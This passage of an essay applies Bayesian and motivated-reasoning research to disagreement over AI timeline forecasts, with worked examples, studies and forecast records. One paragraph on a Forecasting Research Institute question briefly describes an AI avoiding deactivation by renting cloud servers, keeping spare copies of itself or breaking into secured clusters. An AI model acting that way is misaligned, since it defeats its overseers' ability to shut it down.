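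Dorst disagrees, because he thinks searching for a flaw is like searching for a word. Success gives clear evidence, while failure leaves a person wondering what they missed. Knowing about this imbalance doesn't remove it. He also argues that someone who wants only the truth would keep examining unwelcome studies. Part of becoming convinced of a view is learning to answer the arguments against it, so people are better at finding flaws in those arguments. They can expect to gain more accuracy from a search that is more likely to succeed. In his simulations, two groups always examined the study with the greatest expected gain, and their opinions moved apart because each group was better at finding flaws in studies on one side.

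Dorst accepts that people choosing a lifelong policy would expect to be more accurate if they examined both sides equally. He claims only that, in each instance, scrutinizing the unwelcome study more closely can be the best available way to get closer to the truth.

Dorst suggests that differences in skill begin with the arguments people hear from those around them. People may recognize a good argument as good more easily than a bad one as bad, partly because the bad arguments that survive are the ones that sound convincing. In one example, a listener gives a claim a 50% chance and thinks an argument for it is equally likely to be good or bad. Learning for certain that the argument was good would raise the listener's credence in the claim to 60%, and learning that it was bad would lower it to 40%. If the argument is good, the listener becomes 90% sure that it is. If it is bad, the listener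 still gives a 40% chance that it is good. The listener can therefore expect to end at 53% on average. Looking for flaws can weaken or even reverse this effect, but nobody has time to examine every argument. Dorst calls this part of his account speculative.

### Hunting for flaws in a benchmark result

Suppose a model scores high on a major benchmark. Bob, whose credence in AGI by 2035 is 0.20 after reading the headline, checks for contamination and grading errors. His credence would fall to 0.12 if he knew the result was flawed and rise to 0.28 if he knew it was sound. On another day a different model does badly, and Ann, whose credence is 0.70, looks for a broken grader or poor elicitation. Her credence would rise to 0.78 if she knew that result was flawed and fall to 0.62 if she knew it was sound. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the result is flawed and, if it is, a 50% chance of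 finding the flaw. Their searches have the same structure as Haley's.

| Case | Probability | Bob checks a high score | Ann checks a low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw found | 1/4 | 0.20 to 0.12 | 0.70 to 0.78 |
| Flaw missed | 1/4 | 0.20 to 0.17 | 0.70 to 0.73 |
| No flaw | 1/2 | 0.20 to 0.23 | 0.70 to 0.67 |
| Average | | 0.20 to 0.187 | 0.70 to 0.713 |

Bob can expect to become slightly less confident in early AGI, and Ann slightly more. Each check should widen the gap between them by less than three percentage points on average, but forecasters check many results over the years. They will probably remember their conclusions about those results longer than the details, and Dorst's argument for predictable polarization requires this kind of forgetting.

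The comparison with word searches fits contamination best. If Bob finds the test questions word for word in the training data, he knows how to interpret the score. If he can't find them, the developer may still have trained on a reworded version, or on data he can't inspect. He may justifiably suspect that something is wrong with the pattern of correct answers without being able to say what. Grading errors are usually less ambiguous, because anyone who can read all the answers can regrade them. We should therefore expect this kind of drift more from arguments about secret training data than from arguments about published answers.

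Dorst's theory doesn't justify every forecaster who finds fault with unwelcome results. In the table, Bob's credence after a failed search rises on average to about 0.21, and Ann's falls to about 0.69. The standard changes, to 0.23 and 0.67, are larger but go in the same direction. A forecaster who searches for flaws, finds none and never gives the result more credit acts like Kelly's dogmatist.

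The theory also suggests a way to limit the drift. Forecasters could agree on a fixed list of checks, run all of them on welcome and unwelcome results alike, and measure how many deliberately planted flaws the checks catch. If they then updated only on whether a result passed, a pass would be weak evidence whose strength everybody knew, like a red marble. The drawback is that they would have to ignore hunches the list didn't cover. In Haley's case, ignoring such hunches raised her expected Brier score on each string from about 0.08 to 0.17, but kept her estimate of the total at 50.

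## Whether coherent updating is enough for rationality

The Bayesian defence of people who polarize is that their updates follow from their background beliefs. Critics object that this defence also covers people who plainly reason badly, so it does little to show that Ann or Bob reasons well.

### The charge that Bayesian models excuse too much

The objection rests on four premises:

1. Bayes' rule turns a prior and a likelihood ratio into a new credence, but it leaves people almost free to choose both.
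2. Almost any change of credence is therefore coherent for someone. A forecaster can fall from 20% to 10% after a record benchmark score, for example, by giving that score a 40% chance if AGI is near and a 90% chance if it isn't.
3. People can usually find a background belief that leads to the probabilities they need.
4. Some of the people who do this, such as conspiracy theorists, are reasoning badly.

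If all four are true, coherence isn't enough for good reasoning. The political scientist Bullock accepts this conclusion in *Bayesian Updating of Political Beliefs* (2007). He shows that Bayes' rule follows from axioms so basic that any standard of rationality should include them. But he finds "no limit to the amount of evidence that a Bayesian may ignore or misconstrue", and he wants to add restrictions on how people interpret evidence.

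Bullock also complains that Bayes' rule lets people move apart even when they interpret all the evidence in the same way. In his example, two people estimate a quantity that grows by 10% each period. Each raises their old estimate by 10% and then adjusts it towards the latest report. If the reports are so unreliable that they should get less than about 9% of the weight, the gap between the two estimates widens. In one simulation it widened for eleven periods in a row. This is a poor example of Bayes' rule being too permissive, because people who disagree about the size of something that is growing should expect their disagreement to grow too.

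A conspiracy theorist is a better example. Suppose the theorist is 60% confident that a company has secretly built AGI, and an outside auditor then inspects the company. The theorist thinks that a company hiding AGI would make sure the report was spotless, whereas one in five audits of an innocent company would leave some questions unanswered.

| Auditor's report | Probability if the company has AGI | Probability if it doesn't | Theorist's credence afterwards |
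|---|---|---|---|
| Spotless | 0.95 | 0.80 | 64% |
| Loose ends | 0.04 | 0.20 | 23% |
| AGI found | 0.01 | 0 | 100% |

A spotless report makes the theorist more suspicious, and this update is coherent. But coherence also requires the theorist to become much less suspicious if the auditor leaves loose ends. Someone who also took loose ends as signs of a cover-up would gain confidence whatever the auditor reported, and no background belief could make that coherent. Many real conspiracy theorists would probably fail this test. The theorist in the table passes it but still seems to be reasoning badly.

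### Replies to the objection

Jern and colleagues can accept the objection's conclusion, since they claim only that polarization doesn't prove irrationality. They also describe a mistake that their models avoid, which is to discard an unwelcome result completely after deciding that it is probably spurious. A person who does this is left with only the favorable evidence and becomes overconfident, and should instead keep some probability that the result is genuine.

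A second reply is that background beliefs can be right or wrong, and we can often find out which. The theorist's table implies that companies with something to hide get spotless reports more often than innocent ones do. Investigators could check whether companies later found to have hidden something had unusually clean audits. If not, the theorist would have to give up the table or find a reason to reject the investigation as well, and each further excuse makes the whole story less probable.

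Anyone who gives this reply concedes that coherence isn't enough, but they can add a test, which is to ask what reason a person has for a background belief apart from the conclusion it protects.

### Whether one body of evidence can support several credences

How much we can demand of background beliefs depends partly on how many different credences in a claim can be rational given the same evidence. Philosophers who defend uniqueness hold that exactly one is rational, while permissivists hold that sometimes several are.

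Roger White argued for uniqueness in 2005 by comparing reasoning to taking a pill. To apply his argument to forecasts, suppose the evidence on early AGI permits both 20% and 70%. A forecaster could then study the evidence for months, or take a pill that produces one of those two credences at random, and the result would be rational either way. If studying the evidence is still a better way to reach the truth, the evidence must favor one credence over the other.

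Permissivists such as Miriam Schoenfield answer that people weigh evidence by their own standards and think those standards lead to the truth. By those standards, a pill that might give them the other credence would probably lead them astray. But the philosopher G. A. Cohen could have asked why he should trust standards he wouldn't have had if he had studied at Harvard. Dorst raises a related difficulty. People who call their opponents' predictable opinions irrational often hold equally predictable opinions themselves, and nobody can coherently think "AGI is near, but it's irrational for me to believe so."

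The best argument for permissivism is that there seems to be no neutral starting point. Suppose we know only that AGI will arrive between one and 100 years from now. If we spread our credence evenly over the years, AGI has about a 9% chance of arriving by year ten. If we instead spread it evenly over tenfold increases in the waiting time, from one to ten years and from ten to 100, the chance is 50%. Both methods treat the possibilities evenly, and nothing in the evidence favors either. A defender of uniqueness can reply that one of them may be right even if we can't tell which. That is possible, but it is hard to see what would make it right, and there are no past arrivals of AGI to correct a bad starting point.

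Whether permissivism or uniqueness is correct has limited bearing on whether actual forecasters are reasonable. A permissivist can still call a credence of one in a billion unreasonable. A defender of uniqueness can accept both Ann's credence and Bob's if they have different evidence, for instance because they have had different experiences with AI at work. Uniqueness would imply that at least one of them was unreasonable only if they shared all their evidence.

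### Telling motives from priors

Even if we knew which credences were reasonable, we would struggle to tell how a particular person had arrived at theirs. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, models people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a certain conclusion. He proves that each of them has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person who lacks the second motive but ends up with the same beliefs whatever the evidence.

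For example, suppose Bob's evidence supports a credence of 50% in AGI by 2035, but he dislikes the idea and always cuts his odds to a quarter of what they should be. His credence is then 20%. A new result with a likelihood ratio of 3 should bring his odds to 3 to 1, but he cuts them to 3 to 4, or 43%. Someone who honestly started at 20% would also reach 43%, and their credences would match after every further result.

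How people respond to evidence therefore can't show that they are biased. Many researchers had assumed that Bayesians must agree more as they learn, and had treated continuing disagreement as a sign of bias. *Partisan Bias and the Bayesian Ideal in the Study of Public Opinion* (Bullock, 2009) concluded that disagreement among partisans is never clear evidence of bias. Little adds that a Bayesian explanation of someone's updates is also no evidence that they lack a motive. So the networks that Jern and colleagues built for the death-penalty experiment don't show that the students were unbiased.

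Random assignment doesn't automatically show whether motivation is biasing people's reasoning. In one common design, researchers give everyone the same study but randomly vary whether its conclusion suits the reader's politics. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, object that this also changes things other than motivation that affect reasoning. If long-timeline forecasters rated a benchmark study lower when it reported rapid progress, the reason might be that they dislike that conclusion or that they think it conflicts with what they already know.

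Background beliefs can also be seen as either reasonable or distorted. In an experiment by Holyoak and Simon that Jern and colleagues discuss, participants judged a company's lawsuit against an investor who had criticized it online. Those who had read that the investor was honest tended to side with him on all six disputed issues, even on whether an online bulletin board was more like a newspaper or a telephone. Jern and colleagues explain this as sensible trust in an honest man's claims. But Little suggests in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* that people may distort beliefs they don't care about to protect one they do. A forecaster who doesn't care about benchmarks might still misjudge them to protect a belief about AI timelines.

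### Experiments that try to separate them

Some apparent disagreement disappears when people have a reason to be honest. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, offered Americans small payments for correct answers and for admitting that they didn't know, which sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, likewise conclude that such gaps often don't reflect sincere differences in belief. So before trying to explain a split between forecasters, we should check whether they would bet on their stated credences.

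Another approach is to use evidence for which the correct response is known. Hill (2017), in *Learning Together Slowly*, complained that earlier studies of political learning had not measured everything that goes into Bayes' rule. Researchers can measure these inputs by giving people a message and telling them how likely it is to be true. In such studies, people usually update in the right direction but by the wrong amount. *Bayesian or biased?*, also by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared people's political beliefs with this kind of benchmark. More analytic thinkers came closer to it, which counts against the idea that clever people are just better at defending what they want to believe.

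In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Thaler removed the influence of priors. He asked people for their median guess at some number, so that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below it. They then read a message saying the truth was above or below their guess, and judged whether its source was reliable. A Bayesian would learn nothing about the source, because a reliable source and an unreliable one were equally likely to send either message. Participants nevertheless tended to trust messages that would move their beliefs in the direction they preferred. This is good evidence of motivated reasoning, and researchers could run the same test on AI forecasters by asking them to guess a model's unpublished test score.

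*Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) used real ballot measures and varied the order of the information. The order shouldn't affect a Bayesian's final belief, but people who already know which answer they want may pay less attention to information that contradicts it.

In their first study, 1,500 Democrats and Republicans read about six measures that politicians from both parties had supported and opposed. For each measure, participants saw a reason for or against it, and examples of politicians' positions that made it look like either their own party's policy or the other party's. Endorsements from their own party changed their voting intentions more than twice as much as a favorable reason did. They also rated reasons that matched their existing opinion more highly. The endorsements' effect did not differ significantly when participants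 saw them before the reasons, so the study found no sign that party loyalty had distorted how people read the reasons, even though both results look like bias.

In the second study, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a measure. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing for the measure were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%. In an unplanned analysis, a slant in how people took in each piece of information explained about half of the extra effect.

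The second result is worrying for AI forecasting, because many prominent forecasters argue for their timelines in public and know which side they are on before a new result appears. They also know far more about their subject than the participants knew about the ballot measures, which might make them more resistant to the effect or just give them more arguments for their side. The test would also miss some motives. It would not detect Bob's habit of quartering his odds, because that produces no order effect, and Little and Nunnari think a motive that affects only priors is nearly impossible to detect with any design.

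Little and Nunnari report that Lilley and Wheaton compared how people responded to the same information presented as a fact and as a hypothetical. People updated less when it was presented as a fact, particularly when it was unfavorable. Forecasters could guard against this by writing down, before a result comes out, what credence they would have after each possible outcome.

### When both forecasters are coherent and one is wrong

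Suppose an official can spend $10 million now to avoid a $40 million loss if AGI arrives by 2035. Spending the money makes sense if the probability of AGI by then is above 25%. After the first benchmark jump, Ann puts it at 84% and Bob at 16%, so they give opposite advice. Knowing that both updated correctly doesn't help the official. If the official averages their credences, the result is 50%, which is above the threshold, so the official in effect follows Ann's advice without any evidence that she is the better guide.

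Agreement among forecasters wouldn't be enough either. Bullock distinguishes between people's beliefs converging on each other, on the average of the reports they receive, and on the truth. Forecasters who all relied on companies' best scores might come to agree with each other and still all be wrong if the scores are misleading.

The official could learn more by testing the background belief that Ann and Bob disagree about. Before the jump, they gave it similar chances, 63% and 59%, so even several jumps would be weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. But Ann is 90% sure that benchmark gains carry over to real work, while Bob gives this a 20% chance. If a study settled the question, their credences in AGI by 2035 would change as follows.

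| | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Before the jump | 70% | 20% |
| After the jump, if gains carry over | 86% | 40% |
| After the jump, if they don't | 57% | 12.5% |

Whatever the study finds, the jump and the study together move both forecasters in the same direction. If gains carry over, both end up above 25%, and the official can spend the money even though Ann and Bob still disagree. If gains don't carry over, their advice still conflicts. The study would then show that Bob was right about benchmarks, which is some reason to listen to him but doesn't show that he is right about AGI.

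### What supports each side's background beliefs

A background belief has independent support if there is evidence for it that doesn't depend on the forecaster's timeline and isn't the result the forecaster is using the belief to interpret.

Bob's belief that benchmark gains don't carry over to real work has some support. In METR's first trial, AI slowed experienced programmers down, a result that people with short timelines can accept. But the trial dates from early 2025, and METR thinks AI probably helps programmers more now, so this support has weakened.

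Given the trial, Bob can reasonably give a jump less weight. He would still need separate evidence that stalled companies produce more jumps than successful ones to count a jump against AGI.

Many forecasters with short timelines rely on the belief that AI is already speeding up AI research and that progress will keep accelerating as a result. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports the first part of that belief, but METR only guessed how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Naam's rival explanation could account for some of the acceleration.

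The second half has much less support, because a speed-up at one company over one year doesn't show that the process will sustain itself. A forecaster also can't use METR's report to establish that AI is causing the acceleration and then count the same report as separate evidence for early AGI. A company could produce new evidence by randomly choosing which research projects may use AI, as METR did with programming tasks. But it might struggle to find willing researchers, as METR did with programmers for its second trial.

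## What the record of AI timeline forecasts shows

Published forecasts contain little evidence that AI forecasters have been polarizing. Over the past year, most prominent forecasters who revised their timelines moved them in the same direction at about the same time. Forecasters still disagree widely, but the records are too patchy to show whether the disagreement is growing.

### Forecasts over the same months

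The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives dates for an "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Users of the forecasting website Metaculus predict dates for a weakly general system in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and for a stronger one in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The July figures below come from Metaculus's list of questions.

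| Forecaster | Event | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (December 2025) | Mid-2028 (April 2026) |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 (December 2025) | Mid-2030 (April 2026) |
| Metaculus users | Weakly general AI | October 2027 (October 2025) | August 2028 (July 2026) |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | September 2032 (March 2026) | October 2032 (July 2026) |

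Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts earlier, and the gap between their dates shrank slightly. Metaculus users moved their forecast for weakly general AI later and hardly changed their forecast for the stronger system. The Metaculus users had started with the earlier date, so these opposite shifts brought the two sets of dates closer together, even though they look like contrary updating. The two sets of forecasts also concern different events.

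Other prominent forecasters who have published dates for AGI more than once have mostly shifted them in the same direction. In 2023 and 2024 most of them chose earlier dates. During 2025 Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the forecaster Peter Wildeford moved their dates later, while the writer Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone in the comparison who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 chose an earlier date. Their definitions of AGI are only roughly alike, and the comparison can't include a critic such as Naam, who disputes other people's dates without giving his own.

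METR's November report brought the AI Futures authors' forecasts closer together. According to Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, which was earlier than Lifland's median, and both now expect one in 2027. The blogger Zvi puts the chance of that at somewhat under 50%. He writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he changed his view only a little after the report because he had already made his major updates.

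The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* shows a much larger disagreement. The institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date for this, if it happens, was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Someone who gave both of the experts' answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%. The AI Futures forecasters put the chance of AI that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task at 35% to 65% before 2028.

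Different definitions can't explain most of this gap, because the institute asked about AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which is roughly as demanding as the AI Futures milestone. But the institute surveyed its panel before METR's report. If the experts haven't changed their forecasts since, the gap has widened only because the AI Futures authors changed theirs.

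*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the panel, attributes about half of the total variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. This split describes the panel at one time. To detect polarization, the institute would have to compare the same people's answers over time. It has begun to make this possible by repeating a question from summer 2025 about AI's effect on society by 2040.

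### How the dates can mislead

A forecaster's median date can move later even if all the news about AI has been good, because time has passed without the event happening. The quartiles Metaculus published in August 2025 show how large this effect can be. Its users gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 9 January 2026, 50% by 19 April 2027 and 75% by 5 June 2030.

Someone who held that distribution and learned only that no such system had arrived by late July 2026 would have moved their median to mid-2029. This assumes the probability is spread evenly between those dates, which puts about 36% of it on dates that had already passed. Removing that part and rescaling the rest gives the new median. The users' actual median in July was August 2028. That was 16 months later than their median in August 2025, but almost a year earlier than the mid-2029 date expected from the passage of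 time alone. On balance, the news may have shortened their timelines.

This calculation still treats the crowd as one person, but a crowd's median can move when new people join, even if nobody changes their mind. The weakly general AI question had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and about 1,800 in July 2026.

Forecasters also change what they are forecasting. The AI Futures Project admitted in August 2026 that it hadn't been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. Its documentation implied that they did, but some of its authors had explicitly assumed no slowdown. All its forecasts now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. An author who had previously allowed for a slowdown would have had to move their dates earlier even without new evidence.

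Comparing different statistics can make a forecast appear to change. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that news reports had overstated the shift by comparing the most likely year in the old forecasts with the median in the new ones. The most likely year usually comes well before the median, because the remaining probability is spread over many later years. The authors' own medians had changed gradually.

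Some changes in a forecaster's timelines are noise. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) first put his median for a superhuman coder closer to Kokotajlo's than to Lifland's. He then put his median for an Automated Coder close to Lifland's, about two years later than Kokotajlo's. The change came mostly from thinking more carefully, and he remarked that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". A shift of a year or so between two published forecasts may therefore be a poor guide to how someone interpreted the evidence in between.

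Scoring old predictions seems a useful way to see who has learned what, but the results depend on what the scorer counts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and experts less so. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. The AI Futures Project estimated in August that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. Naam estimates that the same scenario overstates the length of tasks AI can do in real work by a factor of more than 100. Todd and the AI Futures Project were also grading their own predictions, though Todd concluded that he had predicted progress that was too slow. A scorecard can't settle the dispute over timelines until the two camps agree on how much weight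 to give benchmarks and ordinary work.

### When the two sides spent eight weeks together

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, rather than timelines, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. The 11 "concerned" participants were experts found through the effective altruism movement and staff at Open Philanthropy, the institute's funder. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. All 22 read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

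| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The two medians moved towards each other, so the groups did not polarize. But the medians moved very little despite the effort involved, and the discussion may not have caused even that small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the attention that AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4.

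The institute also calculated how much answering the participants' best questions would be expected to narrow the gap. One of these questions was what METR, then called ARC Evals, would find before 2030 about whether AI systems can operate autonomously. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by only about 5%.

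The question was also ambiguous, so two people could agree on everything METR found and still disagree about the answer. One criterion was that a system could avoid being deactivated. It was unclear whether a system could meet this by renting servers from several cloud companies and keeping spare copies of itself, or whether it would have to break into secured computing clusters, which would be far harder.

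The institute considered four explanations for why the disagreement lasted. It found moderate evidence against the explanation that participants had failed to engage with or understand one another, because they worked for many hours and could summarize the other side's arguments well. Different expectations for the years to 2030 explained little of the disagreement, while different long-term expectations explained more. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the median forecasts were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. Much of the dispute was therefore about when and in what form the harm would come, including how long AI would take to far surpass humans.

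The fourth explanation was a difference in worldview. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. These are background beliefs, like Ann and Bob's beliefs about benchmarks, but they are much broader, and a single AI release could do little to test them.

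The project included only 22 people, whom the institute chose because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how common such deadlock is. It does show that people can talk with good will and still disagree, even when nobody becomes more entrenched. Participants in both groups thought that seeing whether their peers changed their minds would be highly informative. If many forecasters reason this way, each may be waiting for the others to change their minds first.

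### A test of whether people change their minds too much

Augenblick and Rabin devised a test of rational updating that doesn't require anyone to know what the evidence meant. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, start from the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up knowing more. For a credence p in a yes-or-no claim, they define:

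movement = the sum of the squared changes in p

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

Uncertainty is highest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, over any period,

expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

The martingale property implies that the average squared change in a credence equals the average fall in uncertainty. Let p be the credence now and q the credence after the next piece of evidence, so that the average of q is p. The average squared change is then the average of q² minus p². The average fall in uncertainty is (p − p²) minus the average of (q − q²). Since the average of q is p, this also equals the average of q² minus p².

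Their example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wonders whether both will land heads.

| Tosses | Credence in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% to 50% to 100% | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% to 50% to 0% | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% to 0% to 0% | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 25% to 0% to 0% | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16. Uncertainty starts at 1/4 × 3/4, which is also 3/16, and falls to zero.

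The equality holds only on average, so a good update can leave someone less certain. Under the original table, a release without a jump lowered Ann's probability from 70% to 46%, which raised her uncertainty from 0.21 to about 0.25. When a reader asked whether another year of data should reduce the AI Futures Project's uncertainty about its dates, the reply was that it should in expectation, "but also it could easily go up".

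For AI timelines, the test would need the same people's credences that a fixed event will happen by a fixed date, recorded at regular intervals and not only after AI releases. It could be run before that date arrives, because the equality holds between any two dates. But most of the published record consists of median years, which the test can't use. Someone who puts 49% on AGI before 2030 and 51% on AGI after 2060 can move their median by 30 years by shifting two percentage points. Augenblick and Rabin prove a similar result for averages. Any series of expected values, however much it swings, could be very likely for some rational person, unless we also know how uncertain that person was.

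A single forecaster would take a long time to fail the test. Augenblick and Rabin show that, for a forecaster who starts at 50%, a total movement above 2.69 is enough to reject rational updating with 95% confidence. A swing of 20 percentage points adds 0.04, so a forecaster who swung that far every quarter would need 17 years to pass 2.69.

Pooling data from many people is faster. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across the whole dataset, which 100 forecasters would produce in a year if each changed their credence by five percentage points a month. However, AI forecasters all react to the same releases, so one surprising year could make the whole group look irrational. Researchers would have to allow for this shared reaction or use questions on many unrelated subjects.

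The direction of any failure would also suggest its cause. People who overreact to news, or who forget what they knew before, change their forecasts too much for what they learn. People with a strong confirmation bias change them too little and become too certain. If forecasters in both camps were resisting evidence against their views, we should see too little movement. Augenblick and Rabin instead found about 20% too much among more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. Those who moved a lot on one event also tended to do so on others. AI forecasters may differ, but this is some reason to worry more that they overreact than that they refuse to change their minds.

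One person's smooth record can't show confirmation bias. Erin's credence rose from 57% to 90% in five small steps, so her total movement (the sum of her squared changes) was only 0.02, while her uncertainty fell by 0.16. She was still coherent, because each year she had allowed for a large drop. It would be much more suspicious if many forecasters had records like hers and hardly any had a large drop. The test is also weak at detecting a steady drift towards one answer. It would not flag a group that always moved from 50% to 75%, although no rational group could expect to do that.

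### Finding out where two forecasters part ways

To learn why Ann and Bob disagree, we need them to record more than a date, because we could not infer the reason even from a perfect score on this test.

The most useful thing forecasters could add is a pair of probabilities for a coming result, one if AGI is near and one if it isn't. Suppose that before METR's report, Ann had put the chance of a large AI-driven speed-up at 30% if a superhuman researcher was coming by the end of 2027 and 3% if not, while Bob had said 10% and 8%. Her likelihood ratio would be 10 and his 1.25. Once the speed-up appeared, these earlier estimates would show that they had already disagreed about what it would mean, and neither could change their ratio to suit the result.

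In August, before METR's report, the AI Futures Project published models that put the chance of the speed-up at under 4%. Zvi reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Well-calibrated forecasters will see results they gave a 4% chance about once in every 25 tries, and should sometimes make large updates when they do. A major update after METR's report therefore doesn't prove an earlier mistake, contrary to Zvi's argument. Zvi does ask a good question of people who made such updates: what had they expected METR to find inside Anthropic? Their answers would have been better evidence if recorded in August than if given in November.

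Companies' predictions also need to be specific enough to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits Anthropic for predicting "powerful AI" at all, but criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and for not being accompanied by predictions about what would happen before then. The post therefore restates the prediction so that events could prove it false, and describes what progress before 2027 would have to look like for it to be likely.

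A conditional forecast gives the credence a person would have if some other event happened. The adversarial collaboration depended on these forecasts. In one of its illustrations, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance. Their forecast would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A consistent forecaster's two figures must average to the starting 25% when weighted by their probabilities, as these do, so anyone can check for consistency before the outcome is known. Conditional forecasts are hard to score, though, because they can't be tested if the event never happens.

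AI systems might eventually supply such forecasts cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. They did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The article also warns that conditional forecasts don't show causation. That is a serious problem for choosing policies, but not for interpreting a benchmark, since Ann only needs to know what a high score indicates about AGI.

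Forecasts on auxiliary questions can show how much of a disagreement depends on each assumption. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on one such question, whether AI will speed up AI research. It found that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, a mistake that a question about 2050 could not have revealed for decades.

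The AI Futures Project goes further and publishes each author's assumptions. One of its simpler methods starts from how much AI speeds up programmers today, subtracts 1, and assumes that the remainder doubles at a steady rate until the speed-up reaches the level of an Automated Coder. In August, Kokotajlo put today's speed-up at 2, the doubling time at five months and the final level at 20. The remainder must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. He treats 1.04, the low end of METR's second programming trial, as roughly the lowest plausible value for today's speed-up, and the trial's high end is about 1.2. Changing only that assumption gives these dates:

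| Speed-up today | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2 | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| 1.04 | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

Two forecasters who differ by two years might therefore disagree only about how much AI helps programmers now. Researchers can measure this, though METR's second trial shows that doing so isn't easy. The authors tried not to look at the resulting dates while choosing their assumptions, but say they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views.

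When forecasters publish their assumptions, readers can also see which ones they change. In April, Kokotajlo was so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the length of task an Automated Coder would have to complete from three years to one. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that brings the date forward by about six months, a large part of his total shift of roughly a year and a half. He may have counted the same evidence twice, since Opus 4.6's measured time horizon may already have shortened his timeline. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update found it odd that the team's forecasts still diverged, and asked whether its members were mostly failing to persuade each other. Colleagues who share a forecasting model and most of their evidence can evidently differ by years because they disagree about a few of the model's inputs.

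Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, states the assumptions behind her estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report. She reasons that if AI has doubled the pace of overall progress while training compute has grown no faster than before, then the discovery of better methods must have sped up two- to threefold. If researchers' labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally, their labor must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises this to perhaps ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express. If experiments instead mattered twice as much as labor, the square would become a cube, and labor would have to have sped up eight to 27 times. Because Cotra states her assumptions, a skeptic can identify which step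 they dispute and by how much.

Bets can show which disagreements people are willing to put money on. Ann and Bob nearly agreed about the chance of a first jump. Suppose Ann had bought a ticket from Bob that paid a dollar if one happened, priced halfway between their estimates. Each would have expected to gain only two cents. For a ticket that paid a dollar if benchmark gains carry over to real work, the halfway price would be 55 cents and each would expect to gain 35 cents, so they should bet on that question. They could also bet on AGI by 2035, but that would tie up their money for years, and someone who expects AGI to transform the economy may not care much about being paid afterwards. A bet on benchmarks could pay out much sooner, but they would first have to agree on what counts as real work and who would measure it.
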